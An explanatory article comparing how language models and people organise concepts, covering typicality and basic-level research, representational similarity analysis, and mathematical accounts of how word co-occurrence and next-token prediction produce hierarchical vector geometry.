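# Concept structure in language models and in people

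## What is a concept, and how can a model's concepts be compared with a person's?

Psychologists use the word "concept" to mean what a person knows about a kind of thing. Someone who has the concept of a dog can recognise a dog they have never met and will expect it to bark. Concepts are also organised. People group dogs with cats more readily than with hammers, count dogs and cats as animals, and think some dogs are better examples of a dog than others.

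Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Their internal representations of related things tend to lie close together, often ordered from specific to general, even though the models aren't explicitly trained to sort things into categories. Researchers have been measuring how closely this arrangement matches the human one, using findings about people that psychologists collected decades before these models existed.

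### How people organise concepts

Relatively few concepts, such as "triangle", have a strict definition that every member satisfies and nothing else does. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* gives the textbook view that most concepts have no such definition and that people organise them around the best examples, or prototypes, which have the properties most common in the category.

People's judgments about borderline cases are hard to explain if a concept is a checklist. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty college students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the first belonged to the second, then repeated the questions in another session. The students consistently agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. But they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answers between sessions.

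Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, had by then shown that people also rate some undisputed members of a category as better examples than others. In 1975 she published ratings for 552 items in ten categories, with the orange as a prototypical fruit and the squash as less of one. Psychologists call how good an example an item is its typicality. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reviews studies showing that people categorise typical items faster and learn a category more easily from typical examples. To find out where typicality comes from, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had people list the attributes of items with known typicality ratings. The typical items shared the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories. For example, a robin flies, sings and perches like many other birds, while a penguin swims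 and cannot fly, like a seal.

None of this settles whether a person stores a summary of the category or a collection of remembered examples. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which digitised these classic ratings to compare them with language models, leaves the question open, and most comparisons with models can do the same.

Categories also form hierarchies. A kitchen chair is a chair, and a chair is furniture. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that one level of the hierarchy has a special status. Their argument starts from the way attributes occur together in the world, rather than from the mind. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. An attribute is a good cue to a category if most things with that attribute belong to the category, which means that the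 conditional probability of the category given the attribute is high. The sum of these probabilities over all of a category's attributes measures how well the category stands out from its neighbours. Furniture scores low because pieces of furniture share few attributes. Kitchen chairs share many, but other chairs have nearly all of the same attributes, so these are poor cues to "kitchen chair". The sum is highest at the level in between, "chair", which Rosch and colleagues call the basic level.

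Rosch and colleagues tested the idea in a dozen experiments, the simplest of which was on naming. Students looked at colour pictures of 54 objects and wrote down what each was. Of the 1,618 names they wrote, 1,595 were at the basic level and only one was more general. Students from the same pool made no errors when asked to check the general names, so ignorance of those names does not explain the result. Word frequency does not explain it either. In nine of the fifteen cases where the researchers could compare frequencies, the general word was more common, and students still did not use it. Ruling out word frequency matters for comparing people with language models, because the models learn from word statistics.

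The usual example is that people say "dog" before "animal" or "poodle", although the pictures included no dogs. For the living things that were pictured, Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level to be that of oak, trout and eagle, but for their students it was tree, fish and bird. Researchers therefore have to ask people to find the basic level, because a biologist's classification doesn't show it.

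In 1969 Collins and Quillian proposed that the mind stores such a hierarchy as a network in which an "is-a" link joins each concept to the one above it, canary to bird and bird to animal. Each fact is stored at the highest level where it holds, so "breathes" is stored with animal and need not be repeated for every species. Exceptions are stored lower down, such as the fact that penguins do not fly. This saves space but makes some facts slower to retrieve, because confirming that a canary breathes means following two links. The model therefore predicts a distance effect, in which people answer more slowly when more links separate two concepts.

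Experiments with familiar words gave conflicting results on this. People may have memorised that whales are mammals, in which case they don't need to climb the hierarchy to confirm it. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this problem by teaching people invented categories. When participants learned nested families of artificial bugs, or studied a diagram of the whole hierarchy, the distance effect did not appear, and answers were even faster for longer distances. The effect appeared only when participants memorised pairs of nonsense names with no further information, where the time to confirm a true statement rose from 3.3 seconds for one link to 5.3 for two and 6.9 for three. Murphy and colleagues conclude that climbing the hierarchy is a fall-back. For example, someone who hears that a friend has bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, can use the hierarchy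 to work out that it probably barks. For concepts they know well, people seem to compare features instead.

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, had already questioned the assumption that "is a" means that one class lies wholly inside another. That would make the relation transitive, so if car seats are chairs and chairs are furniture, car seats must be furniture. Hampton asked twenty students for all three judgements, and half of them accepted the car seat as a chair and chairs as furniture but rejected the car seat as furniture. In a second experiment, which covered eight categories, 14 of the 15 students who consistently classed clocks as furniture agreed that Big Ben is a clock but denied that it is furniture. In the two experiments, 22 and 21 per cent of the relevant cases broke transitivity. These figures show that the effect exists, but not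 how common it is in ordinary thought, because Hampton picked the items to produce it and built in an expected rate of 25 per cent.

Hampton checked whether these answers arose because words like "clock" have two senses. If they did, the people who answered consistently should have settled on the narrow sense and rejected the object for both categories. But for the 44 objects that split opinion, about as many of the consistent answers accepted the object for both categories (232) as rejected it for both (230), so ambiguity could explain at most about half of the objects. The counterexamples also didn't make anyone less confident that clocks are furniture. People appear to understand "chairs are furniture" as a claim about typical chairs. On that reading, it is not a mistake to call a car seat a chair but not furniture. A car seat has a back and is for sitting on, like a chair, while the features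 chairs share with furniture are more things like having legs and standing in homes.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training by next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this process a very large number of times with other stretches of text.

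Each token enters the model as a vector, a list that may contain several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector based on the surrounding text. "Bat" starts with the same vector in a passage about cricket as in one about caves, but has a different vector after passing through the layers. The model then compares this final vector with the unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Tokens with larger sums are more probable.

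Suppose, for example, that a model turns the words "A robin is a kind of" into the vector (2, 1), and that the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "bird" and (1, 0) for "tool". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 5 for "bird" and 2 for "tool". The model converts these sums into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only these two tokens, "bird" would get a probability of 95 per cent.

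Researchers call any of these vectors a representation, and their choice of vector matters a good deal. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe have a single static vector per word, so "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. Encoder models such as BERT use the text on both sides of a word and learn by filling in blanks. Decoder models such as Llama and Gemma use only the text to the left and learn by predicting the next token.

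A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. Developers train public chatbots further, using sample dialogues and rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and some models also learn from images. If a chatbot ranks birds by typicality much as people do, the ranking might have come from prediction, from the raters or from the pictures, and the result alone doesn't show which. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore used only base models in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, chiefly two from the Llama 3 family that had each trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. This isolates the effect of the training method, but base models still encounter human taxonomy because they learn from text that people wrote, including encyclopedias and dictionaries, and plenty of that text states outright that robins are birds.

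A language model processes tokens, so researchers need a way to get a vector for a concept. Giving the model only a word doesn't work well when the word is ambiguous, like "bat", so Xu and colleagues use descriptions instead. They show the model some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description followed by an arrow. They take the vector at that last arrow from the second-to-last layer. At that point the model has processed the whole description and is about to produce the word.

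### Measuring the match

Two vectors are similar if they point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Whatever the lengths, it is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

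This works within one model, but it cannot compare a model with a person, because nobody has a list of several thousand numbers for what a person knows about robins. It also cannot compare two models whose vectors differ in length. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the relations between items. Using the same items for both systems, the researcher makes a table for each showing how similar every item is to every other, then correlates the two tables. The people's table can come from ratings or choices, and the model's comes from its vectors.

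For example, the four items robin, penguin, hammer and saw form six pairs. The figures below are invented, and the most similar pair has rank 6.

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| robin, hammer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| robin, saw | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| penguin, hammer | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| penguin, saw | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| hammer, saw | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 minus six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The people and the model both give their two highest ranks to the pair of birds and the pair of tools, so they agree on the groups. They disagree on the finer order, with the tools the closer pair for the people and the birds the closer pair for the model.

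A single correlation combines these two kinds of agreement. Another model could also rank the bird pair and the tool pair at the top but reverse the human order of those two pairs and of the four mixed pairs below them. Its correlation with the human ranking would still be 0.37, entirely because it distinguishes birds from tools. Unless researchers also test within the groups, a moderate correlation in a published study may likewise reflect little more than a few broad divisions.

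The choice of similarity measure also makes some difference. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a few very large numbers in a vector, so Xu and colleagues mainly used rank correlations between vectors in their tables. When they checked both measures against human data, cosine seemed to reflect similarity (cup and mug), while rank correlation also reflected association (cup and coffee).

People are also an inconsistent standard. In an odd-one-out task, participants pick the item least like the other two, and they often disagree, so no model can match all of them. Researchers therefore estimate a human ceiling, which is the best score possible given how much people disagree. For the largest set of such choices, Xu and colleagues put the ceiling at 67.67 per cent, while blind guessing would get 33.3 per cent. A model that scored 50 per cent would have covered nearly half the distance from chance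 to the ceiling, though its score would look poor on a scale that ends at 100.

Those choices are part of THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects that its makers chose to represent what American English speakers commonly name. Each object comes with a description, photographs and category labels, and the wider collection adds 4.1 million odd-one-out judgements and brain recordings from three people who viewed pictures of 720 of the objects. The odd-one-out participants also judged pictures, so a model trained only on text may fall short of the ceiling because the people could see that two objects were the same colour. Such a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that the model's categories are wrong.

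Shani and colleagues digitised older typicality data from the studies of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

WordNet is a large database of English in which experts grouped words by meaning and linked the groups by relations, above all "is a kind of". Many studies use it to test for hierarchy in models because it is large and tidy. But it records an expert taxonomy. Its path from robin up to animal runs through thrush, passerine, vertebrate and chordate, categories that few people think of when they look at a robin. It has no favoured middle level and no measure of typicality, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. In WordNet, if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is always a kind of C, whereas Hampton's students rejected that conclusion in about a fifth of his cases. A model whose vectors reproduce WordNet has learned a real hierarchy,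 but only human data can show whether people's concepts follow the same one.

### Four senses of "resembles"

The claim that a model's concepts resemble ours can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

A model may group things the way people do. To test this, researchers cluster the model's vectors and compare the clusters with human categories, commonly using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. A model can score high without any hierarchy, since birds and tools can form two clean clusters even if the model has no broader categories that contain them.

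A model's concepts may have the same levels, with owl under bird and bird under animal. To match people's concepts rather than WordNet, they would also need something that corresponds to the basic level, the one people usually use to name things, and would need to allow some exceptions to the hierarchy. For example, people tend to agree that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture.

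Each category may have the same internal structure in the model as in a person, with the robin central among birds and the penguin marginal. Clustering doesn't test this, because a model that treated the penguin as the most typical bird could still group every bird correctly. Researchers can test it by correlating a measure of centrality in the model with human typicality ratings, one category at a time.

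A model may also use its concepts as people do. People draw on what they know about birds to name a new one, to guess what it eats and to follow a story about it. A similarity table shows that a structure is present in the model's vectors, but even a close match to the human table doesn't show that the model relies on that structure to produce text. Xu and colleagues, whose results on similarity are among the more favourable, acknowledge that language models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they generate text ordinarily.

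## Why does predicting the next word sort concepts into groups and levels?

A model trained by next-token prediction learns only from text, where "robin" and "thrush" appear in similar contexts, so whatever helps to predict one usually helps to predict the other. Researchers have formalized this observation, first for static word vectors and more recently for next-token prediction. Their mathematics helps explain why related words end up close together and why the broadest divisions between them stand out most.

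### Words in similar company

The starting point is the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. A program with no knowledge of birds could find that "robin" and "thrush" both appear near "nest" and "song", while "hammer" appears near "nail". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* links the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is its use in the language, and credits the linguist Zellig Harris with making it explicit. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), Harris treated distribution as one of several independent ways a language can be structured, alongside meaning and historical change.

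Textbooks usually pair Harris with the British linguist J.R. Firth, who wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette read both men closely in *What company do words keep?* and concluded that their theories differed. Harris dealt only with linguistic forms, whereas Firth also considered context beyond the neighbouring words. Language models learn only from the neighbouring words, which puts them nearer to Harris.

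Harris's hypothesis is that words with similar meanings will have similar distributions. A learning program has to infer in the other direction, from similar distributions to similar meanings, which is less reliable. "Hot" and "cold" fit into almost the same sentences but have opposite meanings. The relation a program can recover this way is closer to belonging to the same group than to having the same meaning. That is often enough for sorting words into categories, since hot and cold are both temperatures.

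### The table behind word2vec

Word2vec (2013) learns static word vectors by distinguishing real pairs of words from fake ones. It pairs a word with one of its neighbours in a text to make a real pair, and with randomly drawn words to make fake pairs. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the main word in a pair and one for when it is the neighbour. Word2vec multiplies the pair's two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and adjusts the vectors to make the sum high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

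Levy and Goldberg worked out the best sum for each pair in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "robin" as the word in 100 of them and "nest" as the neighbour in 1,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would be paired about 100 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 times. Suppose they are actually paired 20 times. With five randomly drawn fake pairs for every real one, "robin, nest" appears as a fake pair about 0.5 times, so the odds that any given "robin, nest" is real are 40 to 1. Word2vec converts a sum *x* into odds of *e* to the power *x*, so the best sum for this pair is the natural logarithm of 40, or 3.69.

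In general the best sum for a word *w* and a neighbour *c* is

log [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*)) ] − log *k*,

where *P*(*w*, *c*) is the share of all pairs that consist of *w* and *c*, *P*(*w*) and *P*(*c*) are the shares in which each occurs, and *k* is the number of fakes per real pair. The first term is called pointwise mutual information. It is zero when two words meet as often as chance would produce and positive when they meet more often. For "robin" and "nest" it is the logarithm of 200, or 5.30, and subtracting the logarithm of 5 gives 3.69 again.

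This quantity can be put in a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Word2vec never builds the table, but its training produces two sets of vectors whose products approximately reproduce it, which is called factorising the table. The match would be exact only if the vectors were long enough for every product to vary independently. In Levy and Goldberg's experiment on English Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table would have about 36 billion cells. Two sets of vectors with 1,000 numbers per word hold about 380 million numbers, roughly a hundredth as many. At that length, word2vec came within 6 to 7.4 per cent of the best possible value of its training objective.

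Compression helps group words because the vectors are too small to store each row of the table separately. They keep the patterns that many rows share and lose the peculiarities of single words. "Robin" and "thrush" have similar rows and get similar vectors. Levy and Goldberg find it intuitive that similar rows lead to similar vectors, but they say they know of no formal proof.

### From neighbouring words to next tokens

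A language model scores every token in its vocabulary against all of the preceding text, not just against one other word. Most tokens never follow a given context. For example, after "The organism that barks is the", a training text might contain "dog" or "wolf" but not "tulip".

According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024), these missing combinations shape the vectors. The ideal probability for "tulip" in this context is zero, but a model computes probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, and no finite score gives zero. Further training therefore keeps widening the gap in score between the tokens that occur after a context and the ones that don't. In the paper's analysis, the scores separate into two parts. One part settles at fixed values that match the relative frequencies, so "dog" can be likelier than "wolf". The other part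 grows without limit and depends only on which tokens occur after the context, not on how often. Because it keeps growing, it eventually determines the directions of the vectors. Two contexts that allow the same set of next tokens end up with vectors in the same direction, even if "dog" is more common after one and "wolf" after the other.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used this result to ask where concepts come from. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which has a 1 where the word follows the context somewhere in the training text and a 0 where it never does. Their illustration uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Here is a smaller, invented version with four words and six contexts:

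| | moves about | grows roots | barks | has gills | bears fruit | grows from a bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to centre the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The column for "moves about" becomes ½, ½, −½, −½, and the column for "barks" becomes ¾, −¼, −¼, −¼. This doesn't affect prediction, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

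Singular value decomposition, a standard method, then splits the centred table into simpler tables that add up to it. In each simpler table, every word has a number and every context has a number. Each entry is the product of the two, scaled by a single number for the whole table, called the singular value. The method extracts the largest pattern first, then the largest pattern in what remains, and so on. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each component a concept, though many are not concepts in the ordinary sense.

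In the small table, the largest component has a singular value of 1.73, the square root of 3. Its word list is ½ for dog and trout and −½ for apple and tulip, so it separates animals from plants. Two more components, each with a singular value of 1, separate dog from trout and apple from tulip. The four specific contexts, such as "barks", together add 1 to the square of each singular value. The two contexts that apply to a whole group add another 2 to the square for animals against plants and nothing to the other two, so the squares are 3, 1 and 1.

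In the theory, a word's vector consists of its entries in these lists, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding singular value. Dog and trout therefore have the same first number but different second numbers, while dog and apple differ in both. Training may rotate all the vectors together, which doesn't change the angles or distances between them.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same pattern in their larger version, whose words included wolf, tiger, sparrow, eagle and shark. The largest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The contexts split the same way, with "uses sunlight for food" on one side and "hunts in groups" on the other. Combining components gives narrower groups, which form a hierarchy that no single component contains. Contexts about animals share a sign on the largest component, those about mammals also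 share a sign on the second, and those about cats share a further sign on the fourth.

The components are harder to interpret in natural text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built one table from simple stories and another from encyclopedia text, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, and most single components had no meaning a person could name. When they grouped words by their signs on the five to seven largest components together, some of the groups made sense, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. These are mostly grammatical classes, which the researchers attributed to the short contexts and small samples. They also found groups related in meaning among the output vectors of GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. They used the vectors because building the full table would have taken too much computation. They judged the groups by looking at the words in them, and only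 some of the possible sign combinations gave coherent groups. This is evidence that meaningful groups exist among the components, but it doesn't measure how much of the structure is meaningful.

The proof also needs strong assumptions, mainly that training can set the vector for each context freely. In a real transformer, the design behind current language models, the same layers compute the vectors for "a robin is" and "a thrush is", so adjusting one also changes the other. Zhao and Thrampoulidis ignore this on the grounds that a large enough network could give any context any vector. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, but Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 256,128 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They suspect that a model with shorter vectors keeps the largest components and drops the rest, and the results of a small experiment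 on artificial data were consistent with this.

Finally, the analysis describes a model trained until it can hardly improve. Zhao and colleagues came close to that with a four-layer transformer, a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. The transformer's vectors closely resembled the ones they calculated from the text alone. That is good evidence that free context vectors are a reasonable simplification at this scale, but a model trained on trillions of tokens is far from those conditions.

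### Why the broad branches come first

In the invented table, the contrast between animals and plants came first because two of the six contexts applied to a whole group. Without those two, all three contrasts would have had the same singular value and there would have been no levels. So the explanation depends on words in real text sharing contexts with their wider category as well as with their nearest relatives.

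Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured this. They took WordNet's "is a kind of" links as the hierarchy and counted the links between two words as the distance between them. They then stripped English Wikipedia down to words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted how often each pair appeared within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. Their measure of co-occurrence for words *i* and *j* is

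*M* = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of all counted pairs that consist of the two words, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the shares for each word. Like pointwise mutual information, it is 0 when two words meet as often as chance would produce, but it always stays between −2 and 2.

The average of *M* fell steadily with distance and closely followed the curve 1.967 × *e*^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the distance in links, so each extra link multiplies the average by about 0.29. At one link, as between bird and animal, the curve gives 0.57, which corresponds to words appearing together about 1.8 times as often as chance. The ratio is 1.2 at two links and only 1.05 at three, so nearly all of the signal comes from words that are close in the hierarchy. Co-occurrence still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same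 depth, so the pattern isn't just due to close words tending to share a more specific ancestor.

They then used a simplified version of word2vec that gives each word a single vector and makes the product of two words' vectors as close as possible to their *M*. In this version the co-occurrence table is also the table of similarities between words, so the next step is to find the components of such a table when similarity depends only on distance in a tree.

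A hierarchy of seven words is small enough to work through by hand. Organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it. Flower and tree are below plant, and bird and fish are below animal. For simplicity, we set a word's similarity to itself at 1 and halve it for each link between two words. Flower then has a similarity of ½ to plant, ¼ to tree and organism, ⅛ to animal, and 1/16 to bird and fish.

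A component of this table is a pattern of seven numbers, one per word, with a special property. If each word adds up the pattern's numbers for all seven words, weighted by its similarity to them, the result is the same pattern multiplied by a constant. The constant is called the eigenvalue, and it measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Take the pattern with 1 for plant, flower and tree, −1 for animal, bird and fish, and 0 for organism. For flower, the weighted sum is

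1 + ½ + ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1.5,

where the positive terms come from flower itself, plant and tree. Plant and tree also get 1.5, the three animal words get −1.5, and organism gets 0 because the two sides cancel. The pattern has come back multiplied by 1.5, so plants against animals is a component with eigenvalue 1.5.

The pattern with 1 for flower, −1 for tree and 0 for every other word works the same way. Flower gets 1 − ¼ = 0.75 and tree gets −0.75. Every other word is equally far from flower and tree, so it gets 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.75, and the same calculation gives 0.75 for bird against fish. The largest component has an eigenvalue of 2.64, and its numbers all have the same sign. It reflects what the seven words have in common and does not separate the branches.

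The plant–animal split is larger than the flower–tree split because it has more words on each side, and words on the same side reinforce each other. For example, plant and tree reinforce flower, and the animal words are two to four links away from the plant words. The flower–tree split has one word on each side, and the two are only two links apart. Three smaller components, with eigenvalues of 0.66, 0.38 and 0.32, contrast levels, such as general words with specific ones.

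To turn components into vectors, scale each pattern so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first four components give these coordinates:

| Word | Shared (2.64) | Plant–animal (1.5) | Flower–tree (0.75) | Bird–fish (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.73 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
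| flower | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0 |
| tree | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.61 | 0 |
| bird | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.61 |
| fish | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.61 |

If each word's vector had only two numbers, the best choice would be the first two columns. Flower and tree would then have identical vectors, but plants and animals would still be far apart. Longer vectors add the finer distinctions. The order also holds without halving. With Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, which falls faster, the plant–animal component has an eigenvalue of 2.71 and the flower–tree component has one of 1.80.

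### The two theorems

Nava and Wyart proved that this happens in a tree of any depth where every word above the bottom level has two words directly below it. Their first theorem is that if similarity depends only on distance, the components fall into two families. A component in one family gives the same number to all words at the same level of the tree, so it can distinguish general words from specific ones but not one branch from another. A component in the other family belongs to a single branching point. Words in the two branches below that point get opposite numbers, which can vary with the level, and all other words get 0.

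This happens because the two branches below "plant" are symmetric. Swapping them changes no distance in the tree, so both branches are equally far from a word like "fish" or "organism", and their contributions to the weighted sum for that word cancel. A contrast between "flower" and "tree" therefore cannot affect the animals.

The second theorem is about order, and it also assumes that similarity is positive and falls with distance. The largest component of the whole tree then gives every word a number of the same sign, like the 2.64 component above. At each branching point, the largest contrast gives positive numbers to all the words on one branch and negative numbers to all the words on the other, as with plants and animals. The largest contrast at a higher branching point always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the largest contrast at a lower one, so broad splits come before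 fine ones. The proof uses the fact that the calculation for a larger subtree contains the calculation for a smaller one unchanged, and that adding words to such a calculation can never reduce its largest eigenvalue.

This guarantee covers only the main contrast at each branching point. Components that compare levels can fall in between, and the second theorem does not fix their positions, although an exponential curve narrows the possibilities. The results also hold for trees with three or more branches at each point, as long as all words at the same level have the same number of branches. In WordNet, however, a category with forty members can sit next to one with two, and the real components of such irregular trees will differ somewhat from those the theorems describe.

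### Tests against shuffled words

The proofs do not show whether real vectors are close enough to the ideal. To find out, Nava and Wyart searched WordNet for sets of fifteen words that form a four-level tree, with two branches below each word except those at the bottom. They found such trees under 21 top words, including "organism" and "cognition", and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. For every tree, they compared the components calculated from the fitted curve with those of actual vectors.

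Comparing components one at a time would be misleading. Flower–tree and bird–fish have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid component, and slight irregularities in the text determine which mixture appears. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the largest *k* components as a set and calculated how much of one set lies within the other. The score is 1 if the sets cover the same directions and averages *k*/15 for unrelated sets. Small irregularities hardly affect the score when a clear gap separates the eigenvalues inside the set from those outside.

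They compared the vectors built from Wikipedia with two kinds of shuffled vectors. In the first, they reassigned vectors at random across the whole vocabulary, so that "bird" might get the vector for "invoice". In the second, they kept the fifteen vectors of a tree together and shuffled only their positions in it. The second test is harder to pass, because fifteen words about organisms resemble one another in any order. The Wikipedia vectors matched the theory better than both kinds of shuffled vectors. The same was true with a different formula for the curve, and for most of the 144 top words under which Nava and Wyart could find seven-word trees. Trees under the same top word share many words, so the numbers of top words, 21 and 144, are better guides to the amount of evidence than the thousands of trees.

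This is a limited test for the Wikipedia vectors. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors from the co-occurrence table instead of training the model, and they derived the theoretical curve from the same table. The test does show that individual word pairs don't scatter around the average enough to hide the hierarchy, which was not guaranteed.

Gemma 2B provides a more independent test because its training didn't involve Nava and Wyart's table or their curve. They took the unembedding vectors of the base model, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and rescaled them so that the vocabulary as a whole varied equally in every direction. These vectors also matched the theory better than shuffled vectors did. In the organism example, a component shared by all seven words came first, followed by the splits. Leaving out the rescaling made little difference.

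The match was much weaker inside the models, though still better than for shuffled vectors. Nava and Wyart tested this by giving Gemma and a small Llama model single words, such as "Animal", and taking the vector from the middle layer. They tried only that layer and only bare words, so another layer or words in context might give a stronger match. So far, the theory is best supported at the output layer, where a model keeps one fixed vector per token, much as word2vec does.

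### What the model inherits from the text

Language models learn from text written by people who already had concepts. Someone who thinks of robins as birds will write "robin" and "bird" in the same paragraph, and is more likely to mention thrushes than hammers in the same article. So when a model's vectors group words as people do, part of the resemblance comes from the people who wrote the training text, and the model did not arrive at the grouping independently.

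Part of the resemblance between models' concepts and people's may also come from the world, if human categories follow the way attributes occur together in nature, as Rosch and her colleagues argued. Writers describe these attributes, so the words for attributes that occur together in nature also appear together in text. Word counts can't separate this effect from writers' own habits of classification, which also make words appear together.

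Each cell of Nava and Wyart's table concerns only two words, so no single cell shows that the division between plants and animals is broader than the one between birds and fish. That order appears only when a method such as factorisation summarises all the cells at once. At least under Zhao and Thrampoulidis's assumptions, next-token prediction does something similar, even though its training objective doesn't explicitly require it.

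Vectors calculated from word co-occurrence in Wikipedia, with no layers and no next-token training, show the same order from broad to fine as Gemma's output vectors. A hierarchy in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything static word vectors lack. To show that a large model has come closer to human concepts, researchers need to compare it with such vectors on the same words and find that it matches human concepts better.

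Nava and Wyart go further and argue that hierarchical geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. In vectors they built from their curve alone, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector. Earlier researchers had attributed this pattern to the concepts' function in the model. Nava and Wyart's evidence shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but not that Gemma acquired it that way. A model that benefited from switching from "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal" might end up with the same arrangement. One way to find out would be to train models on texts with altered co-occurrence and see whether the geometry changes with it.

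### What the theory leaves out

The theory does not cover ambiguous words. Nava and Wyart gave each word a single WordNet meaning and dropped meanings they could not clearly match to a word, which left 11,735 words. "Bat" belongs in two distant branches of the hierarchy, so a single vector for it has to be a compromise between them. The theory does not explain how a language model uses the surrounding text to tell the two meanings apart, although this ability is the main difference between language models and word2vec.

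These analyses also leave out the training of deep transformers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the network with context vectors that can take any value, and Nava and Wyart replace training with a calculation on a table, so neither analysis explains what the layers contribute. A network that uses the same layers for every context might generalise to contexts it has never encountered, for instance by treating a new bird name like the old ones after a single mention. Freely chosen vectors cannot do this, because a context that is absent from the table has no vector.

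The proofs rely on a symmetry that excludes some of what psychologists found in people. In an ideal tree, all words with the same parent are interchangeable, so robin and penguin would be equally good examples of a bird. No level has a special status either, whereas people favour the basic level when they name things. In real text, pairs of words at the same distance in the tree co-occur at different rates, and Nava and Wyart treat these differences as noise. If text contains information about which birds are typical, it must be in those differences.

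## How is a hierarchy of concepts laid out inside a language model?

Word co-occurrence explains why a model's vectors separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. It doesn't explain how the vector for "bird" relates to the one for "animal", or whether the model's predictions depend on that relation. Most work on these questions starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a property as a direction. For example, the vector from "king" to "queen" should point in roughly the same direction as the one from "man" to "woman".

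### Concepts as directions

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) define the direction for a property by the effect of adding it to the model's final context vector. Adding it must make words with the property more probable without changing the probabilities of properties that can vary independently. For instance, adding a direction from male to female should not make the output switch from English to French.

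Three of the four researchers published an earlier version of this definition in 2024. It covered only properties with a natural opposite. "Animal" has no opposite, so the newer version defines a concept by the set of words it applies to. One concept is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, as the words for birds are a subset of the words for animals. The newer version also requires that adding the direction for "animal" leave the odds of a mammal word versus a bird word unchanged. Otherwise the direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and one of its subcategories.

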